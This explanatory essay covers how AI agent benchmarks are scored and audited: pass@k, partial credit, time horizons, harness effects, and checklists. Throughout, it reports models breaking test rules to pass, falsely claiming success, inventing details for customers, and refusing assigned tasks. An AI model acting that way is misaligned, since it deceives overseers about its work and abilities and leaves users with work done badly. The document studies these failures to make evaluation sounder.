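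Evaluators have to estimate pass@k and pass^k from a limited number of runs. Putting the observed pass rate into the formulas makes pass@k too low on average and pass^k too high. A better method is to take every possible group of k runs and find the share with at least one pass, for pass@k, or only passes, for pass^k. Ten runs contain 210 groups of four. If 3 of the runs passed, 35 of those groups contain no pass, so the estimate of pass@4 is 175/210, or 83%. The estimate of pass^4 is zero, because every group of four includes at least one failure.

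The formulas apply to one task at a time, so a benchmark's average pass rate can't be used as *p*. GPT-4o's average pass rate on τ-bench's airline tasks was 42%, and its pass^4 was 20%. If it had had a 42% chance of passing every task, its pass^4 would have been only about 3%, so it must have passed some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Its pass@k score counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so repeated attempts solved most of the tasks it had failed. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol had had a 55.9% chance of solving every task on each attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four.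 It seems instead to have had little or no chance on nearly a third of the tasks.

More attempts also help a system that only guesses. Suppose a guess meets a criterion 5% of the time and a capable system meets it 60% of the time. The criterion works well with a single attempt, because a pass multiplies the odds that a system is capable by 12. With 50 attempts, the guesser has a 92% chance of at least one pass and the capable system is practically certain of one, so a pass multiplies those odds by less than 1.1. The criterion is then nearly uninformative, even though its wording and grader haven't changed. An evaluator who allows a model 50 attempts should also allow the trivial agents 50.

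*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. It sets a target that random play should beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, so even 50 tries would give at most a 0.5% chance of success. The limit is looser for the first level of each game, which serves as a tutorial. In one game, random play beats that level once in 355 tries, so 50 tries would give a 13% chance.

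Requiring an agent to pass on every attempt reduces the effect of luck. The guesser passes a single attempt 5% of the time, but passes two in a row only 0.25% of the time. However, this requirement doesn't rule out a trivial agent that passes for a fixed reason, as the silent agent does on τ-bench.

### Matching the rule to the use

pass@k suits people who can recognise a good attempt. An attacker can run an exploit, see that it fails and try another, and a mathematician can throw away ten failed proofs and keep the one that a proof checker accepts. For such users, Sol's 55.9% on SRE-Bench understates what they could get out of the model, and 68.7% is closer.

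The measure overstates performance when the check is weak. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts are right, and the user's check accepts every right attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. With enough attempts, the user will almost always get an answer that passes the check, but 31% of the answers that pass will be wrong.

pass^k suits work that nobody checks, such as changing airline bookings unattended. It is tempting to read it as the share of customers who get good service, but the single-attempt rate already gives that. What pass^k adds is whether the failures fall on the same requests. Imagine two agents that each handle 90% of requests correctly. One always fails on a fixed tenth of the request types, and the other has a 10% chance of failing on anything. They spoil the same number of bookings, but pass^8 is 90% for the first and 43% for the second. The airline could send the first agent's difficult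 tenth to its staff. With the second agent, the staff would have to check everything.

### Credit for unfinished work

A benchmark must also choose whether to give partial credit within a single attempt. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the guidelines, find the right amount among many receipts, and notice an email that arrives midway and changes what it should do. The grader compares the final state with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average.

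*RSIAgent* (2026), which uses this benchmark to test a method of self-improvement, gives formulas for the two scores that follow. If *sᵢ* is the credit for task *i*, from 0 to 1, and there are *N* tasks, then

partial score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)/*N*

binary score = (number of tasks with *sᵢ* = 1)/*N*

The best agent in the June 2026 paper, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, scored 20.6% with binary scoring and 54.8% with partial credit on the same runs. It therefore earned an average of 43% of the credit on the 79.4% of tasks it didn't finish.

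A gap this large can easily arise because the binary rule requires an agent to meet every checkpoint, just as pass^k requires every attempt to succeed. If an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints, independently of the others, its expected partial score is 95% and its expected binary score is 25%. Real checkpoints are neither independent nor equally weighted, but the gap will generally be wider on long tasks.

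The designers chose partial credit because a binary rule gives the same zero to an agent that achieved nothing and to one that missed a final verification step. On tasks that take people more than 163 minutes, every model they compared scored zero under the binary rule, so the binary score could not distinguish between them. Partial credit can also show evaluators progress toward a dangerous ability before the first complete success.

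Partial credit is less useful to a buyer, since an expense claim with the right receipts and the wrong amount is still wrong. Some checkpoints may also be easy to meet without the ability being tested. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a grader that checks only the places along the way would also give credit for a driving route. The designers looked for such loopholes and for checkpoints that reward shallow progress. Another easy test is to grade the untouched starting state, which shows how much credit an agent would get for doing nothing.

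Partial credit and full completion can rank models differently. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly equal partial scores, 49.5% and 48.9%, but GPT-5.5 finished 13.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 finished 18.2%.

In September OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0. This isn't comparable with June's 20.6%, so the two figures don't show that agents more than tripled their success rate in three months. The September score includes partial credit and comes from an August release of the benchmark, using only the tasks that work offline (82 of the 108, according to *RSIAgent*). The closest June figure is 54.8%, but that also covers a different set of tasks. The fair comparisons are within OpenAI's own table, where Sol scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. A partial score of 72.6% also doesn't show how many tasks Astra finished, since arithmetically the share could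 be anywhere from zero to 72.6%.

### Time horizons as a choice of threshold

METR's time horizons turn pass rates into a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% horizon, the time that people typically take for tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the calculation. METR runs a model about eight times on each task, measures how long people take, and fits a logistic curve to the model's successes against the logarithm of the human time. With *H* for the 50% horizon, the curve for a task of length *t* is

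P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵝ)

where *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The 50% threshold is a choice, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance of success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which quotes METR's data file as it stood in early October 2026, lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures imply a *β* of about 0.6, and the 90% horizon on the same curve would be about 18 minutes.

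The threshold also affects how models compare. GPT-5.2 has a 50% horizon of about 5.9 hours, half that of Opus 4.6, but its 80% horizon of 66 minutes is almost the same as Opus 4.6's. The advance between the two models therefore looks big at the 50% threshold but very small at 80%, which matters more to someone who needs reliable results. The evidence for either comparison is weak, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. It saw little sense in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. METR also warned that horizons differ enormously between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software.

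A company that uses a model's work without reviewing it needs at least the 80% horizon, and probably a stricter one, since one failure in five is likely too many. The 50% horizon may be too strict for an attacker who can try again. However, retrying would help much only if the model passes each task of that length half the time, rather than passing half of the tasks every time, and the 50% horizon doesn't show which is true.

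### Runs in which the model broke the rules

A counting rule also has to cover runs in which a model passes by means the test forbids. METR normally counts these runs as failures. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of them than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs.

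| Treatment of runs that broke the rules | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

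Counting the rule-breaking runs as failures is correct for the task, because the model did not do it in the required way. But these failures are weaker evidence about ability, since the model might have succeeded without breaking the rules. Counting the runs as successes makes them false accepts. Leaving them out is fair only if they resemble the other runs, and in this case it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. If Sol had followed the rules throughout, its horizon would probably have fallen between the first figure and the last, which differ by a factor of at least 24.

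METR relied instead on benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. That judgement is reasonable, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores speed

ARC-AGI-3 scores how efficiently an agent succeeds as well as whether it does. The benchmark has 135 games, each with several levels, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The foundation behind it, ARC Prize, counts every move that affects the game as an action, while reasoning is free. A level that the agent doesn't finish scores zero. For one that it does finish,

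level score = min(1.15, (human actions/agent actions)²)

*VISTA* (2026) gives this version from the official scoring program. The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow up to 132%, although the paper's text sets the maximum at 115%. The human figure is the median number of actions among first-time players who finished the level. If an even number of players finished, it is the higher of the two middle values.

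An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with five levels, an agent that matches the human baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. An agent that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each scores 25%, so an agent can win every game and still get a low score.

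The rule has changed since the launch. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best player, who might have been lucky, and that the cap was 100%, so one poor level spoiled the score for an otherwise excellent game. ARC Prize describes a score of 100% as beating every level at the median human's efficiency or better, but the new cap means this is no longer strictly necessary. Scores of 115% on levels 2 to 5 add up to 16.1 points, and full marks require only 15, so an agent could be very slow on level 1 and still get them.

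ARC Prize also states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game beat it. This criterion is close to pass@10 with ten different people. In the published records for the 25 public games, players completed the game in 145 of 342 plays (42%). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on these games under the official rule. A model's score is therefore easier to interpret beside that 48% than beside the 100%, though the games in the private test sets are harder.

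### One model, two harnesses

Astra's results on the private games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models depend heavily on the harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six levels of reasoning effort, three of which are shown here.

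| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had argued for the second kind of harness in July. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. It scored 38.3% when the reasoning was kept and the history was summarised. OpenAI argues that its models learned to work with these settings and that customers use them that way. ARC Prize replies that a minimal shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. ARC Prize now publishes both results. The Provider Adapter score is more useful for choosing a product, and the Standard score for comparing models from different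 companies.

A harness can also contain part of the solution. In early tests, researchers built harnesses while looking at three of the public games. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on a further game the model scored 0.0% with and without it. This suggests that the harness contained strategies that happen to fit some games. OpenAI says its two settings do not target ARC-AGI-3. They only preserve what the model has already worked out, so Astra's 99.9% is harder to attribute to human help. Whether success in one harness is enough to show that a model has an ability depends partly on what an ability is.

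The 99.9% is also the best of six results, which range from 96.7% to 99.9%. OpenAI's comparison table lists each model's highest score across effort levels, which amounts to taking the best of several full runs of a benchmark. Taking the highest score adds only a point or two here, but with the Standard harness the six scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%.

The same table lists Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote on Astra's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that this comparison had spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, without any mention that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score.

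## How scoring rules are audited and repaired

Many of the faults described so far were discovered only after a benchmark had been used for months or years. An audit is a deliberate search for such faults, ideally before anyone relies on the scores. Auditors use different methods, but a thorough auditor would run the six checks in this table and then publish the remaining error.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
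|---|---|---|
| State the ability | Tasks that call for some other ability | Faults in the grader |
| Run trivial agents | Criteria that agents without the ability can meet | Shortcuts that take some skill |
| Run a reference solution | Impossible tasks, graders that don't work | Rejection of other correct solutions |
| Submit deliberately wrong solutions | False accepts | Mistakes the auditor didn't think of |
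| Inspect unexpected passes and failures | Shortcuts, leaks, unclear instructions | Faults that produce believable scores |
| Have people regrade a sample | Rates of false accepts and false rejects | Rare errors, faults in the task itself |

### Auditing a simple task

Suppose an agent gets a folder of 200 documents, 12 of which are invoices from March, and has to put those 12 in a new folder. The grader passes an attempt if the new folder contains all 12.

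The auditor first writes down what the task should test, such as the ability to find an invoice's date by reading it. If the file names contain the dates, an agent can complete the task without opening any invoices. Checking the grader would not reveal this, because the grader can score every attempt correctly.

The auditor next runs trivial agents. One that does nothing fails, as it should, but one that moves all 200 documents passes. The auditor needs to run both, just as finding τ-bench's floor required a data-dumping agent as well as a silent one. Zhu and colleagues recommend that graders also check the parts of the environment that should stay the same, which would catch the agent that moves everything.

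A script that moves the 12 correct files is then the reference solution. If it passes, the task is possible and the grader accepts at least one correct attempt, though it may reject other correct ones. BIRD, the benchmark of database queries, has a question about the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, one reasonable query returns all of them and another returns only one. Zhu and colleagues consider both correct, but the grader compares results with those of a single reference query. An auditor should therefore try several correct solutions that work in different ways.

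The auditor also submits wrong solutions, such as a folder with one invoice missing and a folder with an extra invoice from April. The grader rejects the first but passes the second, because it ignores extra documents. Agents' own mistakes are a good source of wrong solutions that an auditor might not think of. To test KernelBench, Zhu and colleagues sampled three generated kernels for each task in the benchmark's first level and had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws and write tests that would expose them. They checked these tests by hand, then ran them on the whole collection and found the 31-point overstatement.

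Unexpected results can point to faults that nobody thought to test for. Zhu and colleagues advise investigating seemingly easy tasks that agents keep failing, since these may be impossible, and agents that succeed only on hard tasks, since they may have found a shortcut. The explanation is usually in the transcript, the record of an agent's messages and tool calls. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives examples from two large reviews. The team behind Princeton's HAL leaderboards, which collected 21,730 runs, found a data leak in an agent used on τ-bench. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, who analysed 6,390 transcripts, found a model that had used the answer-submission tool to refuse about 30% of its tasks. Those refusals lower the score but are little evidence of whether the model could have done the work.

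This check depends on something looking odd, but a benchmark can contain many false accepts and still look normal if stronger models outscore weaker ones and no model scores near 0% or 100%. Regrading a random sample of both passes and failures by hand can find them. Even if 50 regraded passes contain no mistakes, up to about 6% of all passes could still be false accepts (the upper 95% confidence limit).

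Reviewers who regrade attempts also need clear rules. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* used eight attempts to settle its labelling rules and excluded those eight from the 150 it reported on. The rules should be based on the task, not on the grader's criterion, because a reviewer who looks only for the 12 invoices will agree with the grader about every attempt, including the one that moved all 200 documents.

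Finally, the auditor publishes the floor score, the estimated error rates in both directions, and a list of tasks with known faults. Zhu and colleagues wrote an example report for BIRD. It gives the share of wrong answers found in a sample of 500 tasks, a database expert's score (92.96%) and the score of an agent that does nothing (0%). In the report, they also advise readers to use each system's confidence interval rather than its success rate alone.

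### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned checks like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Ten items concern task validity, such as whether the agent can access the answers and whether old data remains from an earlier run. Another 20 concern outcome validity, but only those that fit a benchmark's grading method apply to it. The last 13 cover reporting, including confidence intervals, human scores and the scores of trivial agents. A benchmark gets one point for each item it satisfies.

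The researchers collected 78 benchmarks: those that eight leading AI companies had used in announcements and technical reports between January 2024 and March 2025, plus award winners from academic conferences. They set aside simple question sets and short programming exercises, and studied 17 benchmarks for agents. They then assessed ten of the 17 that had public code, favouring popular ones and covering every type of ability and grading method. The results therefore describe prominent benchmarks, and the rate of faults among less prominent ones could be higher or lower.

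Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. According to the detailed score sheets, five had both kinds of validity fault, and only Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, had neither.

These counts show how common faults are but not how much they matter. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, is among the seven with task faults only because its instructions don't state the versions of tools such as Python. In SWE-Lancer, which is in the same group, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work.

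The score sheets also contain inconsistencies. WebArena loses a task-validity point because an agent that does nothing passes some of its tasks. τ-bench has the same fault but gets all ten task-validity points and loses points under outcome validity. The main text criticises WebArena for using a model judge without validating it, but the score sheet gives WebArena credit because its developers had measured the judge's accuracy. These inconsistencies don't affect the experiments with trivial agents, which anyone can repeat, but they suggest that two people should fill in a checklist independently and compare answers.

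A benchmark with a good checklist score can also have faulty tasks. SWE-bench Verified got every task-validity point, partly because each task comes with a working human fix, and it got the point for having verified its tests. OpenAI's engineers later read the tasks one at a time and judged 82 of the 500 faulty, mostly because the tests rejected correct patches.

### The repair of CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. Yuxuan Zhu and Antony Kellermann, who co-wrote the checklist, had helped create CVE-Bench, and the checklist team used the benchmark to show how developers can apply the checklist to their own work.

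The audit found two faults in the benchmark. For one type of attack, the grader treated signs of a possible attempt as proof of success, which overstated performance by 32.5 percentage points. The other fault emerged in trial runs, when agents passed one type of attack suspiciously often. The test environment contained a shortcut, and closing it lowered success rates by 10 points. The paper's headline figure, a 33-point cut in overstatement, seems to be the first result rounded up, not a total for both.

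Cybersecurity experts confirmed the result, which is stronger evidence for the repair than the lower score is. A lower score doesn't prove that a repair is right, because a grader that rejected every attempt would lower the score even more.

### Passes that break the rules

A particular pass can be unsound even if the benchmark has been audited. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined such passes on τ-bench, where an agent can leave the database in the correct state after misinforming the customer or skipping a required step. They call this a "corrupt success".

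In one audit, three models each attempted every task four times, and GPT-5 read the transcripts together with the airline's or shop's policy. An attempt kept its pass only if it met six further conditions: the agent's actions followed the policy, its statements about the policy, the data and its own actions were all true, it respected the customer's wishes, and it answered every direct question.

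| Model | Retail, original | Retail, all conditions met | Airline, original | Airline, all conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

On the airline tasks, the share of passes with at least one violation ranged from about 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral. In retail, Mistral led Kimi by 7 points on the original score but trailed it by 11 once the conditions applied. Mistral often invented details such as prices and confirmation numbers, while most of Kimi's violations concerned the policy.

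GPT-5 was both one of the tested models and the judge, so its verdicts need checking. Cao and colleagues checked a random sample of 150 reported errors by hand and confirmed 89%. They then read all 131 airline passes that the judge had disqualified and agreed with it in about 94% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. This suggests false alarms were uncommon. However, both reviews covered only violations the judge had reported, so they don't show how many it missed, or whether it missed more of its own than of other models'.

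Whether a corrupt success is a false accept depends on the task. τ-bench requires agents to follow the written policy, so an agent that makes a forbidden change has clearly not done what it was asked. A clumsy description of a refund rule is a weaker reason to withdraw a pass, but it counts just as much, because one violation of any kind is enough to withdraw it. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk, which would probably reduce the range of 27% to 78%, though it is hard to say by how much.

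The six conditions would not solve the silent-agent problem either. An agent that never replies breaks no rule and tells no lies, so it would probably fail only the condition about answering questions. The manual review found another kind of accidental pass. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry it out.

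### Whether the agent worked out the answer

An agent that can search the web may come across the answer to a test question. A transcript can show that the agent saw the answer, but not whether it would have got the question right without it. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, designed an experiment to distinguish these cases.

A model received the same question under three conditions: it could search the normal documents, the same documents with an added sentence stating the correct answer, or the same documents with a matching sentence stating a wrong answer. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The main test used 135 questions, each with four kinds of search interface.

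| Model | Normal documents | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

Success depended on the value that the extra sentence supplied. The wrong version lowered scores, but it would have raised them if the sentence had helped only by drawing attention to a useful document. The gap of 19 to 26 points between the last two columns combines the benefit of a leaked answer with the harm done by a false one. For Llama, about 18 points came from the correct answer and 8 from the wrong one.

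Leaked answers can also hide differences in ability. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points with normal documents but trailed it by 0.6 points when the correct answer was available, a gap too small to show which was better.

Luo and Peng also tried to detect from the transcript alone whether an agent had used a leaked answer. They looked for a single document that covered both the question and the agent's answer. This worked well in the main test, where the detector separated these runs from successes that used the normal documents, with an AUROC of at least 0.92. They then split the information between two documents so that neither was enough by itself. The models still used it, but the detector's AUROC fell to 0.38 for Llama and 0.14 for the larger Qwen model, both worse than guessing. An auditor who searches transcripts for one suspicious page could therefore miss an answer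 that the agent pieced together from several.

The experiment used small, older models on one set of questions, and Luo and Peng say it doesn't estimate how often leaks occur in practice. The method also requires rerunning the agent with altered documents, so an evaluator can't apply it to a saved run.

### Whether a recorded pass holds up

Sediqin and colleagues checked recorded passes in four ways, working mainly from the files that benchmarks already save. They reran the benchmark's own grader on the saved output, traced where the values in the answer came from, compared the agent's claim of success with the new grade, and had the agent repeat the task five times. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 did (42.2%).

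It would be wrong to conclude that the other passes were all false accepts. The repetition check rejects a pass if the five runs give mixed results. An agent that passes a task 80% of the time has a

1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵ ≈ 67%

chance of mixed results, so it would often lose a pass that it had earned. Such an agent may be too unreliable for unsupervised work, but it plainly has some ability to do the task. On Terminal-Bench, where this was the main reason for rejection, 68 of the 180 passes belonged to tasks with mixed results.

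The repetition check is rather unstable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had mixed results on 25% of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam in one series of runs, and on 46% of 50 tasks drawn from those 87 in another series with the same settings.

Running the same grader again doesn't reveal a lenient criterion, because an attempt that passed under it will pass again. The check did find between two and nine recorded passes per model that failed the second time. Grading the same output five times always gave the same result, so chance in the grader doesn't explain the difference.

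The new grades also exposed false claims of success. Across 97 tasks, the researchers confirmed 17 by Claude Opus 5 and 55 by Sonnet. Slightly more than half of Sonnet's involved no concrete defect but overstated the results, for example by saying that every check had passed when the agent's own numbers were slightly too low.

Tracing the values comes closest to a search for false accepts. It found no real computation behind 1 of Opus 5's 22 recorded passes and 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21. The researchers tested this check by planting correct answers in runs that it had cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 planted answers that had no source in the run, but only 2 of 45 that code had written out, so there could be more unearned passes than it found.

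### Who carries out the audit

Models now do some of this work, which makes audits much cheaper. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had models compare each task's instructions, reference solution and grading code. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, their system found 12 faults that the benchmark's developers confirmed. On 50 tasks from the biology benchmark BIXBench, it matched 83.3% of the faults experts had identified, for less than $15.

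*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) applied an auditing agent to 168 benchmarks and reported serious problems in more than a quarter of the tasks. Experts reviewed some of the findings to check whether the reported faults were real. This kind of review is better at identifying false alarms than at finding faults the agent missed.

Auditors often have an interest in the result. A benchmark's designers know the tasks best, but a serious fault reflects badly on their work and may force them to withdraw published scores. Outside researchers can publish the faults they find, which gives them a reason to look hard and perhaps to count minor problems. In Tu and colleagues' audit of ScienceAgentBench, the auditor proposed faults and the designers confirmed them. This guards against false alarms, but designers may be slow to accept a real fault.

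A company that sells models benefits when an audit removes false rejects, because its scores rise, but it has less reason to look for false accepts among its own passes. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified tasks that its own model kept failing, so the audit could only raise scores, whereas Yu and colleagues started from patches that had passed. The incentive may be reversed for dangerous abilities, because a low score helps a company that wants to release a model. Auditing a random sample of passes and failures, chosen before anyone sees which model it favours, would remove much of the influence of these incentives.

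A model could also be lenient when it audits models from its own family. Sediqin and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as their judge, but on Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol received the most verdicts of unearned success. People checked all 49 of these verdicts and agreed with them. This is some evidence against favouritism in that study, although the judge may have overlooked other violations.

### Comparing scores before and after a repair

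A repaired benchmark is a different test, and old scores usually can't be converted by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. Under the score equation, the change depends on what share of the tasks an agent can do. Suppose agents always pass the tasks they can do, and a repair lowers their chance of passing the ones they can't do from 38% to zero. An agent that can do 20% of the tasks drops from 50% to 20%, while one that can do 80% drops only from 88% to 80%.

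How evaluators make old scores comparable with new ones after a revision depends on what has changed. If only the grader has changed, they can regrade the saved attempts of older models. If they have only removed tasks, they can recalculate the old scores on the tasks that remain. A model that passed 60 of 100 tasks scores 67% after the removal of ten tasks that it failed, though its abilities are the same. If the instructions or the environment have changed, evaluators have to rerun the older models, which is impossible if the developers have withdrawn them. After a revision as extensive as FrontierMath's, a score is hard to interpret without the benchmark's version number.

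Removing the tasks flagged by the automated audit of 168 benchmarks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some rankings. Someone who compared a new model's score on the cleaned set with an old model's score on the full set could mistake this increase for progress. Removing any group of difficult tasks would raise the average, so the increase doesn't prove that the removed tasks were faulty.

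Changes in ranking are also weak evidence that a repair mattered. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten of SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in its tests. Correcting those errors changed the order of neighbouring agents no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes did.

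Dong and colleagues propose a different kind of score for tasks that produce a quantity, such as the speed of a program. It uses the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's result and a reference result, within fixed limits, and each reference carries a date. This makes it easier to update the benchmark. If *x* is the agent's result and the reference changes from *r*₁ to *r*₂, then

log(*x*/*r*₂) = log(*x*/*r*₁) − log(*r*₂/*r*₁).

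When a task's reference changes, every agent's score on that task moves by the same known amount, within the limits, so old and new scores remain comparable. If a repair changes which results count as correct, evaluators have to regrade the old attempts or run the models again.

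## What evidence would show that a score measures an ability

If auditors repaired every task in SWE-bench Verified so that its outcome validity was perfect, a model's score would be exactly the share of the benchmark's 500 issues, from 12 Python projects, that the model resolved. Companies use such scores to claim that a model is good at software engineering, but perfect grading doesn't justify that broader claim.

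Psychologists have long had the same problem with intelligence tests. They use the word "construct" for an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or reasoning ability, and they disagree about what evidence would show that a test measures one.

### Three accounts of construct validity

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of construct validity. In the oldest, from 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from its "nomological network", its lawlike relations to other constructs and to observable things. Reasoning ability, for example, should correlate with working memory but very little with emotional intelligence. A reasoning test is valid if its scores show these relations, so researchers check that the scores correlate with scores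 on tests of related constructs (convergent validity) and much less with scores on tests of unrelated ones (discriminant validity).

Samuel Messick in 1989, and later Michael Kane, treated validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. That person has to state the interpretation and intended use, list the assumptions behind them, and give evidence for each assumption. The same score can therefore support one conclusion but not another.

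In 2004, Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a simpler definition, under which a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlation alone can't establish this. For example, bathroom scale readings correlate with people's height, but the scales respond to weight.

The three accounts give different meanings to the claim "this score measures software engineering ability".

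| Account | What the claim means | Evidence it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach and Meehl | The score has the relations that theory predicts for software engineering ability | Strong correlations with tests of related skills and weak ones with tests of unrelated skills |
| Messick and Kane | A stated conclusion about the model follows from the score | Support for every assumption between the score and the conclusion |
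| Borsboom | Models have this ability, and differences in it produce differences in the score | Experiments that change the ability and observe the score |

Under Cronbach and Meehl's approach, researchers would write down the predictions before testing any models. Good software engineers can find bugs in unfamiliar projects, review other people's code and learn new programming languages, so models with high scores should also do well on tests of these skills. The score should depend much less on how well a model remembers a project's release notes than on these skills. GPT-5.2's success on the Django task with an unstated parameter counts against the last prediction.

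For Messick and Kane, the claim is too vague to assess until someone says what they want to conclude from the score. A company might want to conclude that a model can fix bugs in the company's code with little supervision. It would have to assume that the model does as well on new issues from the same 12 projects, that those projects resemble its own, and that patches that pass the tests need little further work. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches, so the last assumption looks weak. The company could settle for a narrower conclusion, perhaps that the model often finds a working fix that a programmer then has to tidy up.

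On Borsboom's account, researchers would have to find out what makes a model good at software engineering, strengthen or weaken only that, and see whether the score changes. An easier experiment would be to remove what the model has learned about the later history of the 12 projects. If its score dropped sharply, memory would be one cause of the score, however well the score correlated with other programming tests.

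### Which account to use for language models

Freiesleben wants researchers who test language models to start from Cronbach and Meehl's account. He objects to Borsboom's account because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers have found mechanisms inside models for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing as convincing for a broad ability. Freiesleben thinks it would go too far to conclude, as a strict follower of Borsboom might, that benchmarks don't measure abilities, because talk of abilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

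He complains that Messick and Kane explain how to defend a conclusion about reasoning but offer little help in saying what reasoning is. Kane accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them.

Under Freiesleben's procedure, researchers first choose a network and then build a benchmark for each narrow task in it, such as continuing a number sequence. They combine the task scores into ability scores and check whether these correlate as the network predicts. He suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of human mental abilities, partly because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. The checking is easier with language models than with people because a researcher can run the same model on far more tests than a person would sit through.

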